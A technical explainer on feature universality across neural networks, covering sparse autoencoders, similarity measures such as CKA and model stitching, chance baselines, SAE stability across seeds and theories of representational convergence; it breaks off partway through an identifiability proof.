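# Predicting when different neural networks learn the same features

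## What feature universality is and what a forecast of it would say

Feature universality is the tendency of separately trained neural networks to develop the same internal features. The tendency is partial, so two image classifiers that differ only in their random initial weights share some features but not others. Nobody has yet established a general rule for predicting how much two networks will share, or which of their features will recur.

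### Networks, activations and features

A neural network takes an input, such as an image or text, as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, sums the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The last layer produces an output, such as a label for the image or a guess at the next word. Each layer is made up of neurons, and the number a neuron produces for a given input is its activation. The activations of a whole layer form a vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons.

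Developers choose an architecture (the number, size and wiring of the layers), a body of data and an objective that scores the output. An optimizer, a rule for adjusting weights, then changes the weights in small steps to improve the score. A training run is one complete execution of this procedure. It starts from random weights, and the seed is the number that determines those weights and often the order of the data. Running the same procedure with two different seeds produces two different sets of weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, says that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies the internal workings of trained networks to find out what they have learned.

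A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe neurons in the vision model InceptionV1 that respond to curves at a particular angle, and another that responds to dog heads whichever way the dog is facing. A feature can also be spread across several neurons, and researchers usually take a feature to be a direction, meaning a weighted mix of neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write a layer's activation vector as a sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each W is the direction of one feature and each x is the strength of that feature in the current input. They say that a satisfactory definition of "feature" is hard to find, and they consider three without adopting any, so a prediction that "the same feature" will recur is only as definite as the procedure used to identify features.

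### Why neurons mislead, and what a sparse autoencoder does

One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues found no property that these share, not even a subtle one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives an example for language models, where a single neuron may respond to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in a network small enough to inspect completely. They trained the network to compress five synthetic features of unequal importance into two dimensions (h = Wx) and then reconstruct all five (x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)). When the features were dense, meaning active on nearly every input, the network stored the two most important at right angles to each other and dropped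 the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, it stored more than two by letting their directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbors. The interference does little harm when features are sparse, since they seldom occur together and the ReLU can filter out some of the noise. Superposition is also easier in large spaces, because a space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the toy results carry over to real networks.

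If superposition is common, a neuron-by-neuron comparison of two networks can miss features that they share, because each network may spread the same feature over a different handful of neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing the mixture. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first while leaving the first unchanged. In the notation of *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), an encoder turns an activation vector h of D numbers into a code z of K numbers, with K much larger than D:

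z = f(W_e h + b_e)

A decoder then rebuilds the original as closely as it can:

ĥ = g(W_d z + b_d)

The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct activations with little error from a code in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry of the code is a latent with its own direction in the model's activation space, so the autoencoder approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few of these directions. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) used 32,768 latents for Pythia-70m, a small language model with 512-dimensional activations. Researchers interpret a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active.

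A latent is an estimate of a feature, and the estimate can be wrong. Lan and colleagues cite earlier findings that a notable percentage of latents are specific to one autoencoder, so a feature that seems to be missing from a second model may be missing only from that model's autoencoder. *What, Where, and How* (2026) points out that two autoencoders also don't share an ordering of latents, so latent 500 in one need not correspond to latent 500 in the other. Researchers therefore have to pair the latents themselves and state the measure and threshold by which a pair counts as a match.

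*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) avoids the pairing by training a single autoencoder on four language models at once, after translating their activations into a common space. On the same input, any two of the models shared roughly 24 of their 32 active latents (converted from reported overlap scores of 0.59 to 0.61). One latent responded to cardinal numbers across the models, and another to words for nationalities. But the translation already partly aligns the models, so this agreement is weaker evidence than a match between two separately learned lists of features.

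### Convergent learning and the universality claim

The question predates sparse autoencoders. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) trained four copies of a slightly modified AlexNet on the same ImageNet photographs, each from a different random start. Their accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of one another. Li and colleagues then compared two of the copies layer by layer, matching each neuron in one with the neuron in the other whose activations correlated with it most. Some pairs were almost perfectly correlated, but 17% of the neurons in the first convolutional layer had no match with a correlation above 0.5. That share rose to 37%, 63% and 92% in the next three layers, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

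Those numbers are a good reason to treat universality as a matter of degree. The two networks had the same architecture, data and accuracy, yet they shared most of one layer and hardly any of another. The percentages also depend on the cut-off of 0.5 and on the decision to count neurons. Since superposition can spread a shared feature over several neurons, 92% may well overstate how different the fourth layers were. The future work Li and colleagues proposed covers most of the inputs a forecast would need. They suggested comparing networks with different architectures or different subsets of the data, and checking whether particular training methods raise or lower the convergence.

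Five years later Olah and colleagues made the idea a general claim, the last of three they labeled speculative: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. They showed curve detectors, and detectors for a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in four vision architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). They had also seen such features in models trained on pictures of places instead of ImageNet. They called this evidence anecdotal and left open whether these low-level features were typical or exceptional. Others have since made stronger claims, including the Platonic Representation Hypothesis that models approach one common representation of reality as they grow.

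### Four claims of rising strength

Saying that two networks learned the same features can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is often not evidence for another. Suppose two language models, A and B, both had some French in their training text.

The weakest claim is that networks A and B have similar overall geometry. Their geometry is similar if sentences that lie close together in A's activation space also lie close together in B's. Researchers have many ways to score this representational similarity, but a high score does not identify any single feature.

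A stronger claim is that the models share a subspace, a small group of directions that together carry the same information in both models even though the individual directions differ. Model A might split French into a latent for prose and a latent for dialogue, while model B splits it into one for formal French and one for slang. Li and colleagues imagine one network with six filters for human faces and another with five, so a one-to-one pairing would leave one filter unmatched. They tested for this kind of sharing by predicting each neuron from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network, with a penalty that kept the number of neurons in the sum small. On average, the sum needed about five neurons in the first layer and two or three in the second. The predictions were poor in the deeper layers, and they could not fully explain why.

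A still stronger claim is that both models have the same single feature, such as one latent for French in A and one in B. Correlated activity is evidence for this claim but doesn't prove it. Olah and colleagues warn that a fur detector and a dog-body detector could be highly correlated and still be importantly different features. Similarly, a latent for French and a latent for accented letters would agree on most of a corpus of English and French, but only the latent for accented letters would activate on Portuguese.

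The strongest claim is that both models use the same mechanism, meaning they compute the feature from the same earlier features and use it the same way later. This would be false if, for example, A recognized French by its short function words and B by its accents. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, caution that networks may learn similar features in different ways. They define strong universality as the same features and circuits arising in all models with similar training, and weak universality as models following common principles but each implementing them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

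For any given feature, each claim in this order is more demanding than the last, but the stronger claims do not always imply the weaker ones. Two models could share the French latent exactly and differ in nearly everything else. Lan and colleagues test a claim that falls between geometry and single features. They pair latents by correlation, then test whether the paired latents have similar spatial arrangements in the two models, allowing for rotation. Earlier researchers had noticed, for instance, that latents for the months of the year lie in a circle in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama-3 8B. Lan and colleagues set aside the question of whether such latents capture the "true" features of the data.

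### The forecasting problem

A forecast predicts what a comparison of two models' internals will show, using facts available before anyone makes the comparison. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes a deep learning system by its architecture, data, task and learning rule, and counts the starting weights as part of the learning rule. For forecasting, it is convenient to keep architecture and data as separate categories and group the rest as training conditions: the objective, the optimizer, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into the units a model reads), the length of training and the seed. An experimenter can record all of these, but they interact in complex ways, which Simon and colleagues see as the difficulty.

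The output can take two forms. A feature-level forecast gives the probability that one particular feature of model A has a match in model B. A pair-level forecast gives the amount that A and B will share overall, for example the fraction of A's features with a match in B. If A has n features and pᵢ is the probability that feature i has a match, the expected fraction is

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

so a full set of feature-level forecasts yields a pair-level one. The reverse does not work. An expected fraction of 60% fits a case in which every feature has a 60% chance of recurring, and it fits equally well a case in which 60% of the features are certain to recur and the rest are certain not to. Anyone who cares about the French latent in particular needs to know which case it is.

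We can consider that latent as model B becomes less like A in stages. In the first stage, B differs from A only in its seed. B has seen as much French as A and has the same capacity to store it, so the forecast depends on whether training finds the French feature on every run or only on some. The 2015 results show that training two networks with the same recipe does not guarantee a match, at least between neurons.

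Now suppose the training data also differ, and B's text contains a tenth as much French as A's. A useful rule would have to predict how the probability of a match falls as the feature becomes rarer, and whether there is an amount of French below which B has no separate direction for it.

In the third stage, B also has a different architecture, with more layers and fewer neurons in each. The forecast must then also specify which layer of B to look in. It must also account for each layer having fewer dimensions in which to represent features, because in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the features a network represents depend on their importance and sparsity and on the number of dimensions available. A pair-level forecast has the same three stages but predicts a single number at each.

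### What a forecast would be good for

Interpretability research is slow, and researchers do it one model at a time. Suppose a team has found the French latent in A, checked it and built a filter on it. When the developer replaces A with B, the team must either repeat the work or trust that the results hold for B. With a feature-level forecast, they could judge which choice is reasonable. Teams face the same choice with steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. Lan and colleagues hope that researchers could transfer these vectors between models with similar feature spaces after a suitable transformation.

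Whether universality holds also affects which research is worth doing. Chughtai and colleagues argue that if it holds, lessons from small models will transfer to the large ones in use, and that if it fails, researchers should shift toward automated methods that can interpret large models directly. Olah and colleagues imagine a "periodic table of visual features" if universality is complete. If there is none, they imagine researchers focusing on a few socially important models and hoping those models stop changing every year. They also allow for an intermediate case, where only some lessons transfer. A forecast would be useful in that case, because with complete universality or none, the answer would be the same for every feature.

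Simon and colleagues list ten open directions for a theory of deep learning, and the tenth asks in what sense large models trained differently learn similar representations. They see the central difficulty as one of method, because different measures of similarity compare different aspects of the geometry, and it is unclear which of them stay stable across training regimes. They also ask for the largest range of experimental settings in which convergence appears, which they call the "representation universality classes". In physics, a universality class is a set of systems, such as some fluids and some magnets, that obey the same laws near a critical point despite having different ingredients. For networks, it would be a set of training recipes that all lead to the same representations. Membership in a class is all or nothing, but the sharing that researchers have measured comes in degrees,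 so a workable forecast may have to predict how much two networks share rather than whether they belong to the same class.

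## Measuring how much two models share

Predicting how much two models share requires a numerical measure, and researchers have several to choose from. For all of them, an experimenter runs the same n inputs through models A and B and records the activations of one layer in each. The activations form two tables, X for A and Y for B, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron (or each latent, if the experimenter has trained SAEs). The measures differ in how they compare the tables, and each is designed to ignore certain differences. For instance, two networks that hold the same features in a different order should not count as different.

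### Five measures

The simplest measure is the correlation between a column of X and a column of Y. If aᵢ(t) is the strength of A's latent i on input t, and bⱼ(t) is the strength of B's latent j, then

r = Σₜ (aᵢ(t) − āᵢ)(bⱼ(t) − b̄ⱼ) / √( Σₜ (aᵢ(t) − āᵢ)² × Σₜ (bⱼ(t) − b̄ⱼ)² )

where the bars are averages over the inputs. The correlation is 1 when two latents rise and fall together exactly, even if one is always ten times as strong as the other. To look for A's French latent in B, a researcher correlates it with every latent in B and keeps the highest value. This is unreliable for rare features. A latent that is active on one token in 500 will be active only about 20 times in a sample of 10,000 tokens, so the correlation depends on very few events.

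If we match each latent in A to its most similar latent in B, several latents in A can end up with the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, avoids this by finding the one-to-one pairing π with the largest total similarity, Σᵢ s(i, π(i)). Suppose A's French latent has a similarity of 0.90 to B's latent 1 and 0.80 to B's latent 2, while A's latent for accented letters has similarities of 0.85 and 0.10. Pairing French with latent 1 leaves accented letters with latent 2, for a total of 1.00. The algorithm chooses the other pairing, which totals 1.65, so the French latent does not get its closest partner. When the two lists are equally long, the algorithm pairs every latent, even those with no real counterpart, so researchers count a pair as a match only if its similarity is above some threshold.

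Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole layers. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high when pairs of inputs that have a large inner product in A also have a large one in B. It runs from 0 to 1 and does not change if someone rotates either space. Directions with a lot of variance dominate the sums, so a feature that is active on one input in a thousand could be missing from B and hardly change the score.

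Mutual nearest neighbors is a more local measure. For each input i, the researcher lists the k inputs closest to it in A, lists the k closest in B, and counts how many appear on both lists:

(1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

If k = 10 and an input's two lists share four entries, that input contributes 0.4 to the average. The measure depends only on which inputs are closest, not on how far away they are.

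Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. The experimenter runs an input through the early layers of network A, passes the result through a small trained map T, and feeds the output into the later layers of network B. The score is how much worse this hybrid performs than B alone. T has to be simple, because a powerful map could compute features that A lacks. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) summarizes work by Chen and colleagues (2025), who used affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) between language models of different sizes. They used these maps to transfer SAE weights from the smaller model to the larger one, then trained the larger model's SAEs starting from those weights, which saved substantial computation.

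| Measure | Differences it disregards | Strongest claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Highest correlation | Order of latents, scale of each latent | Same single feature |
| Hungarian matching on correlations | Order of latents, scale of each latent | Same single feature, one-to-one |
| Linear CKA | Order, rotation, one overall scale | Similar overall geometry |
| Mutual nearest neighbors | Order, rotation, one overall scale, any distortion that keeps the same neighbors | Similar local geometry |
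| Stitching with an affine map | Order, rotation, scale, stretching of single directions | Shared subspace that B can use |

None of the five measures can establish the strongest claim from the previous section, that both models compute a feature by the same mechanism. Other measures include a universality score that researchers have applied to 162 vision models.

A forecast about individual features needs correlation or matching, because the other measures give one number for a whole layer. A forecast about a pair of models can use any of the five measures, but a rule that predicts CKA well may not help predict how many latents recur.

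### Scores that rise with model size

Most of these measures give unrelated activations a nonzero score, called the chance baseline. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this baseline depends on the size of the models. If researchers ignore the baseline, larger models will look more alike even when they are not.

One cause is width, the number of neurons in a layer. CKA adds up squared covariances between every neuron in A and every neuron in B. When the layers are independent, each measured covariance is still slightly above or below zero, and squaring prevents these errors from canceling. If each layer has d neurons with unit variance, the sum over n inputs averages d²/(n − 1). For independent Gaussian noise, the full CKA score is roughly d/(n + d), so two unrelated layers of 4,096 neurons would score about 0.80 on 1,024 inputs. Real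 activations usually vary along fewer directions than they have neurons, so the inflation should be smaller, but it still grows with width. The baseline for mutual nearest neighbors with k neighbors is k/(n − 1) at any width, or about 0.01 for 10 neighbors and 1,024 inputs.

The other cause is depth. Researchers rarely know which layer of B corresponds to a given layer of A, so they often compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs, and two 48-layer models give 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance scores tends to be larger than the highest of 144. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum under chance is at most μ + Cσ√(log M), where M is the number of pairs, μ is the average chance score, σ measures its spread and C is a constant. The same problem affects the search for a latent's best partner, because the highest correlation found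 by luck increases with the number of candidates.

Their correction works for any of these scores. They shuffle the rows of Y, so that A's activations on one input are compared with B's activations on another, and recompute the score. They repeat this 200 times, sort the shuffled scores together with the real one, and take the value at the 95th percentile as a threshold τ. The calibrated score is

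max( (s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0 )

where s is the real score and s_max is the highest possible one, usually 1. If the study reports the best pair of layers, the shuffled runs must do the same. Each shuffle then uses one reordering for all of B's layers, searches all the pairs again and records the maximum. Correcting each pair separately and then taking the maximum leaves some of the inflation in place.

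Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis from the previous section. They compared vision models from five families with language models from three, 204 pairs in all, on 1,024 images with matching text. Before correction, the CKA between vision and language models correlated at 0.86 with the language model's capability. After correction, the correlation was 0.45, and the calibrated scores showed no systematic rise with model size. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbors stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that gives weight only to inputs very close together showed no alignment after correction. More capable models therefore have more nearest neighbors in common, but the distances between those neighbors don't match.

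This removes much of the evidence for global convergence in the comparison tested, but two language models that differ in their seed could still have very similar overall geometry. The bigger problem for forecasting is that an uncorrected CKA score partly measures width and depth. A predictor fitted to such scores could appear to learn that large models share more, when it had only learned how the score varies with width and depth.

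Shuffling also has limits as a baseline. It assumes that any input could be exchanged for any other, which is false for neighboring words in one document. Gröger and colleagues say that grouped data need restricted shuffles. Shuffling also destroys every connection between the two sets of activations, including trivial ones, so two untrained networks might score above a shuffled baseline just because both respond to sentence length. Comparing trained networks with untrained ones would be a stricter test of whether training produced the similarity.

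### How far a sparse autoencoder agrees with itself

Measuring shared latents introduces another error, because an SAE's latents depend partly on its random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same model and data with different seeds, and found that two of them shared as few as about 30% of their latents. All of the disagreement came from the SAEs, since there was only one underlying model. If SAEs from two different models also shared 30% of their latents, we could therefore conclude almost nothing about how different the models were.

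The stability ceiling is the agreement between two runs of the same extraction method on one model, and it varies a great deal between studies. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured it for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, using a billion tokens of activations per SAE. A TopK SAE keeps only the strongest latents on each token, in this case 64, and sets the rest to zero. They used the same data in the same order for every SAE, so only the starting weights differed.

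They took one SAE as the anchor and searched for each of its latents in the other 95. A latent counted as present if the cosine between its direction and some direction in the other SAE was at least 0.7 (a cosine of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle). The reappearance rate of latent i is then

p̂ᵢ = (number of other SAEs that contain it) / 95

Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if this rate was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. They found that 52.2% of latents were stable and 9.8% were unstable. The average rate was about 0.75, so two of these SAEs would share about 75% of their latents. This is far above Paulo and Belrose's 30%, but the two studies matched latents differently. Paulo and Belrose required a one-to-one pairing and checked it against both the encoder and the decoder, whereas Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions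 and let latents share a partner. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched to one-to-one matching, it selected almost the same latents, so the pairing rule alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

The type of SAE also matters. An older design penalizes the total activation instead of fixing the number of active latents. With about 62 latents active on each token, only 0.3% of its latents were unstable and 81% were stable. But it reconstructed the activations less accurately, with an explained variance of 0.833, compared with 0.892 for the main TopK setting. (Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average.) With more training, the unstable fraction fell at first but then leveled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

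Unstable latents also matter less to the model. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and automatic descriptions of them more often mentioned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable latents for every stable one to allow for the difference in frequency, but removing the unstable ones still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's prediction of the next word. These properties might help to predict which latents are stable. They also mean that a latent missing from a comparison between models is more likely to be rare and superficial than a feature the model relies on.

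The evidence suggests that unstable latents are often not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of the unstable latents in each SAE occupied a smaller part of the space than those of the stable ones, equivalent to about 59–65% of its dimensions instead of about 80%. Some overlap between these regions in different SAEs is expected because they are large. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions captures about 60% of any vector's squared length on average. The stronger evidence is that the main directions of the region in one SAE described the unstable latents of an SAE trained from another seed almost as well as that SAE's own directions did, even when only a few directions were used.

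They then built an artificial case with 100 true features in 32 dimensions to show how this could happen. Of these features, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly on every run. They also found the plane consistently, but the features in it had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25. Many different sets of directions can describe activity within a plane, and the seed determines which set the SAE learns. As with the two models that split French differently, matching would count these latents as absent, while a measure of shared subspaces would find them. Gerasimov and colleagues note that the artificial case shows the mechanism is possible, not that it explains every unstable latent in a real model.

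SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had few stable latents, but automatic descriptions of their latents could still get high scores. A high-scoring description is therefore not evidence that a latent corresponds to anything the model learned, and a study of universality should not rely on matching descriptions alone.

The amount of data used to train the SAE also affects the result. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four types of SAE on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens of activations from Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B. They compared each SAE with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, running the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder's directions and once on the decoder's. They counted a latent as shared only if both runs matched it to the same partner and both cosines exceeded 0.7.

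For BatchTopK SAEs, a variant of TopK, on Gemma-2-2B, 2.2% of latents were shared at 5 million tokens, 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, so good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the latents have settled. The similarity threshold for counting a latent as shared affects the result as much as the amount of data does. For BatchTopK on Qwen3-8B at 50 million tokens, 73% of latents were shared at a threshold of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7. Loose thresholds admit some poor matches. In one pair with moderate similarity, the latent from the SAE trained on less data responded to words about cancer and disease, while its partner in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code.

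These percentages are not a stability ceiling, because Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data. They may also be higher than independent runs would produce. In two of the three printed examples, the matched latents have the same index in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). Among at least 16,000 latents, such matches would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same random weights. If they did, some of the agreement comes from that shared start, and SAEs with separate seeds would presumably share less.

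Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the two SAEs will converge on the same latents given enough data. One condition is that the training objective has a single best set of latents, apart from their order. This condition can fail for the 20 features in a plane. If several sets of latents describe the plane equally well, more data will not make the SAEs converge on the same set, which fits the plateau at 8% unstable latents.

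### Are features the same up to a rotation?

Comparing directions across two models is harder than comparing them within one, because the two models' axes need not correspond. McCann argues that this mismatch explains most of the apparent difference between models. In McCann's view, models with different seeds learn the same features, but one model's activation space is a randomly rotated copy of the other's.

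The experiment used a tiny model trained to match brackets and nine copies of Pythia-70m with different seeds. Both are transformers, the usual architecture for language models, in which each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. McCann trained an SAE on the residual stream of one seed and applied it unchanged to another. The reconstruction usually failed, with an average explained variance between −2.11 and 0.75 depending on the position in Pythia. McCann then fitted a rotation R, using the activations of both models on the same text, to minimize

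‖YR − X‖

and applied the SAE again. Explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The fitted rotations also looked random in two respects. Their distance from "no rotation" averaged 31.99, where a random rotation in 512 dimensions would give 32.00, and the angles by which they turned the space were spread as evenly as random ones.

In a forum post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann asks readers to scrutinize both the claim that the rotation is random and a comparison of two checkpoints from one training run. That comparison covers only one layer of one model. The request is reasonable because several parts of the argument are weak.

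The high recovery after rotation is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. As a control, McCann fed the bracket model's SAE random noise with the same averages and covariances as real activations. The noise scored between 0.94 and 0.98, and the rotated activations of the other seeds scored between 0.976 and 0.990. So the SAE could reconstruct almost anything with the right averages and covariances, and most of the recovery could come from matching those statistics without matching any features.

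A more direct test is whether individual latents are active on the same inputs. In Pythia, the average correlation between a latent's activity on one model and on the other rose from 0.01–0.08 before rotation to 0.25–0.44 afterward. Between 15% and 51% of latents had a correlation above 0.5, depending on the position in the network, so many still respond differently. McCann accepts that some of the difference remains but still concludes that SAE features are universal up to rotation.

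McCann's results also conflict with each other. McCann reports that latents in different Pythia seeds have partners with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 before any rotation. If the second model's features were a randomly rotated copy of the first's, the best match among 4,096 candidates would have a cosine of only about 0.16, since cosines between random directions in 512 dimensions have a standard deviation of about 0.04. The SAEs may have all started from the same weights and changed little during training, since McCann used only 65,536 tokens of Pythia activations to train and evaluate them. If so, the high cosines reflect the SAEs' starting weights rather than any similarity between the Pythia models. Retraining the SAEs with separate seeds would show whether this is right. McCann presents the high cosine as the standard evidence for universality, but Lan and colleagues, one of the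 groups cited for it, paired latents by correlation, which does not require the two models to have corresponding axes.

The evidence that the rotation is random is weaker than its precision suggests. A matrix that shifts every coordinate by one place is not random, but it would have a distance of exactly 32 and perfectly even angles. McCann ruled out simple reorderings like this with a separate test, but other structured rotations could pass. Even a random rotation would not be evidence for shared features. Developers usually draw the starting weights without favoring any direction, so we should expect two seeds to have unrelated axes whether or not they learn the same features.

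Researchers should still align the spaces of separately trained models before comparing their directions, and aligning models of the same width with a rotation takes little compute. The claim that features are the same after rotation needs a better control. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann offers to give up the theory if rotation fails to improve reconstruction in models with 10 billion or more parameters. This test is too easy because almost any sensible alignment would improve on a negative score. A harder test would fit the rotation to shuffled inputs, as in the calibration of Gröger and colleagues, and measure how much better the correctly paired inputs do.

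### Correcting for chance and the ceiling

With a chance baseline and a stability ceiling, a researcher can put an observed level of agreement on a more useful scale. Suppose 40% of the latents in model A have a match in model B. After shuffling the inputs, 5% still have one. When the researcher trains two SAEs on model A alone, they match on 65% of latents. The corrected agreement is

(0.40 − 0.05) / (0.65 − 0.05) = 0.58

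so the two models achieve 58% of the agreement that this method could have detected beyond chance. If we had corrected only for chance and kept 1 as the maximum, the result would have been 0.37. Most of the apparent disagreement in the example comes from the SAE.

The corrected score is sensitive to the ceiling. It would be 0.70 with a ceiling of 0.55 and 0.50 with a ceiling of 0.75. A single pair of SAEs is therefore not enough to estimate the ceiling, and the uncertainty in that estimate should carry over into the corrected score.

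The correction assumes that all three numbers come from the same procedure, with the same type and size of SAE, amount of training data, inputs, matching rule and threshold. The SAEs also need independent starting weights in every comparison. If the SAEs on A and B started from the same weights while the two on A did not, the corrected score could be too high, or even exceed 1.

It also assumes that the SAE is equally reliable on both models. The example uses a ceiling measured only on A, but B's latents might be much less stable. It would be safer to measure both ceilings and report the result for each, or to use an average such as √(ceiling for A × ceiling for B).

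The hardest assumption to check is that the latents an SAE fails to reproduce are no different from the rest. The GPT-2 results suggest that they are different, since unstable latents are rarer and more superficial. If rare features are also less likely to recur in another model, 0.58 will overstate how much the models share, because the correction in effect treats unstable latents as shared at the same rate as stable ones. A partial remedy is to measure the reappearance rate of each latent and compare the models only on latents that are stable in both. The resulting score doesn't cover unstable latents, so it requires no assumption about how often they are shared.

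## Theories of why networks converge, and what they predict

To predict how much two networks will share, we need reasons to expect some training choices to increase sharing and others to reduce it. Several theories offer such reasons, but they all face the difficulty that a network's outputs don't determine its internals. Suppose one layer multiplies its input by a matrix W₁ and the next multiplies the result by W₂, with no nonlinear function in between. For any invertible matrix T, we can replace W₁ with TW₁ and W₂ with W₂T⁻¹ without changing any output, because T⁻¹ cancels T. The activations between the layers do change, and T can stretch or skew them almost arbitrarily. A theory of convergence has to explain why training would arrive at similar internals when so many others would produce the same outputs.

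### Three mechanisms behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks with different objectives, data and even types of input are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave. In the analogy, images and sentences are shadows of one underlying world, and better models recover more of that world. The paper proposes three mechanisms for this convergence.

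The multitask scaling hypothesis assumes that every task and every training example rules out some representations. A representation that can solve ten tasks can also solve any five of them, so the set that solves all ten is usually smaller. With fewer possible solutions, two models should end up closer together, so training on more tasks or more data should make them share more features. Predicting the next word counts as a varied set of tasks in this argument. The weak step is the inference from fewer solutions to more similar ones, because a set can shrink while its remaining members stay far apart. In the example with T, adding tasks that depend only on the output of W₂ would not restrict T at all.

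The capacity hypothesis assumes that an objective has one best representation. A larger network can compute more functions, so it is more likely to be able to learn that representation. Two large networks should therefore both learn it, even if their architectures differ, while two small ones may learn different suboptimal representations. The hypothesis predicts that larger models share more features, and that models with different objectives also converge, but only if those objectives have similar optima.

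Greater capacity could also make networks less alike, since a network with a billion parameters can fit the same data in more ways than one with a million. The simplicity bias hypothesis holds that larger networks still converge because deep networks tend to find simple fits, this tendency grows stronger with size, and few simple fits exist. Some of the tendency comes from explicit regularization, such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and some comes from training itself. The hypothesis again predicts that larger models share more features, and that stronger regularization should also increase sharing. But the argument needs a notion of simplicity that applies to internal representations as well as outputs, since networks that differ only in T compute the same function.

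Huh and colleagues also prove convergence in an idealized world, for networks that learn which observations tend to occur together. The proof requires each observation to correspond to exactly one underlying event, so that a picture and its caption carry the same information. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows. They therefore suggest that the information two inputs share, along with each model's capacity, limits how far their representations can align. This predicts that representations can align more closely when the inputs share more information. In a preliminary test, language models aligned better with vision models when the captions were more detailed.

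None of the three mechanisms predicts how closely networks will align. In the main comparison of language and vision models, alignment rose with the language model's ability but reached only 0.16 on a nearest-neighbor score with a maximum of 1. The later recalibration for chance left the upward trend largely intact for nearest neighbors, but not for CKA. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference between the models.

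### Objectives that fix the last layer

Identifiability theorems give conditions under which a model's outputs do determine part of its internals. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove one for models that assign probabilities to outputs by

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. Here f(x) is the vector of M activations just before the output, and g(y) is a learned vector for the output y. In GPT-2, f(x) represents the text so far and each token in the vocabulary has its own g(y). The theorem makes three assumptions:

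- Models A and B both have this form, with the same M.
- They give exactly the same probabilities on every input.
- There are M pairs of outputs whose differences g(y) − g(y′) are linearly independent in A, and the same holds for those pairs in B. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition.

It follows that f_B(x) = Q f_A(x) for some invertible matrix Q, which is the same for every input.

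The proof starts with the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities of any two outputs, y and y′. This equals f(x)·(g(y) − g(y′)) because the denominators cancel. Both models assign the same probabilities, so this log ratio is the same for both. Each log ratio is one linear measurement of f(x), and M independent measurements are enough to determine a vector with M entries. If we put each model's M difference vectors into the columns of a matrix L, then L_Aᵀ f_A(x) = L_Bᵀ f_B(x), and inverting L_Bᵀ gives Q.

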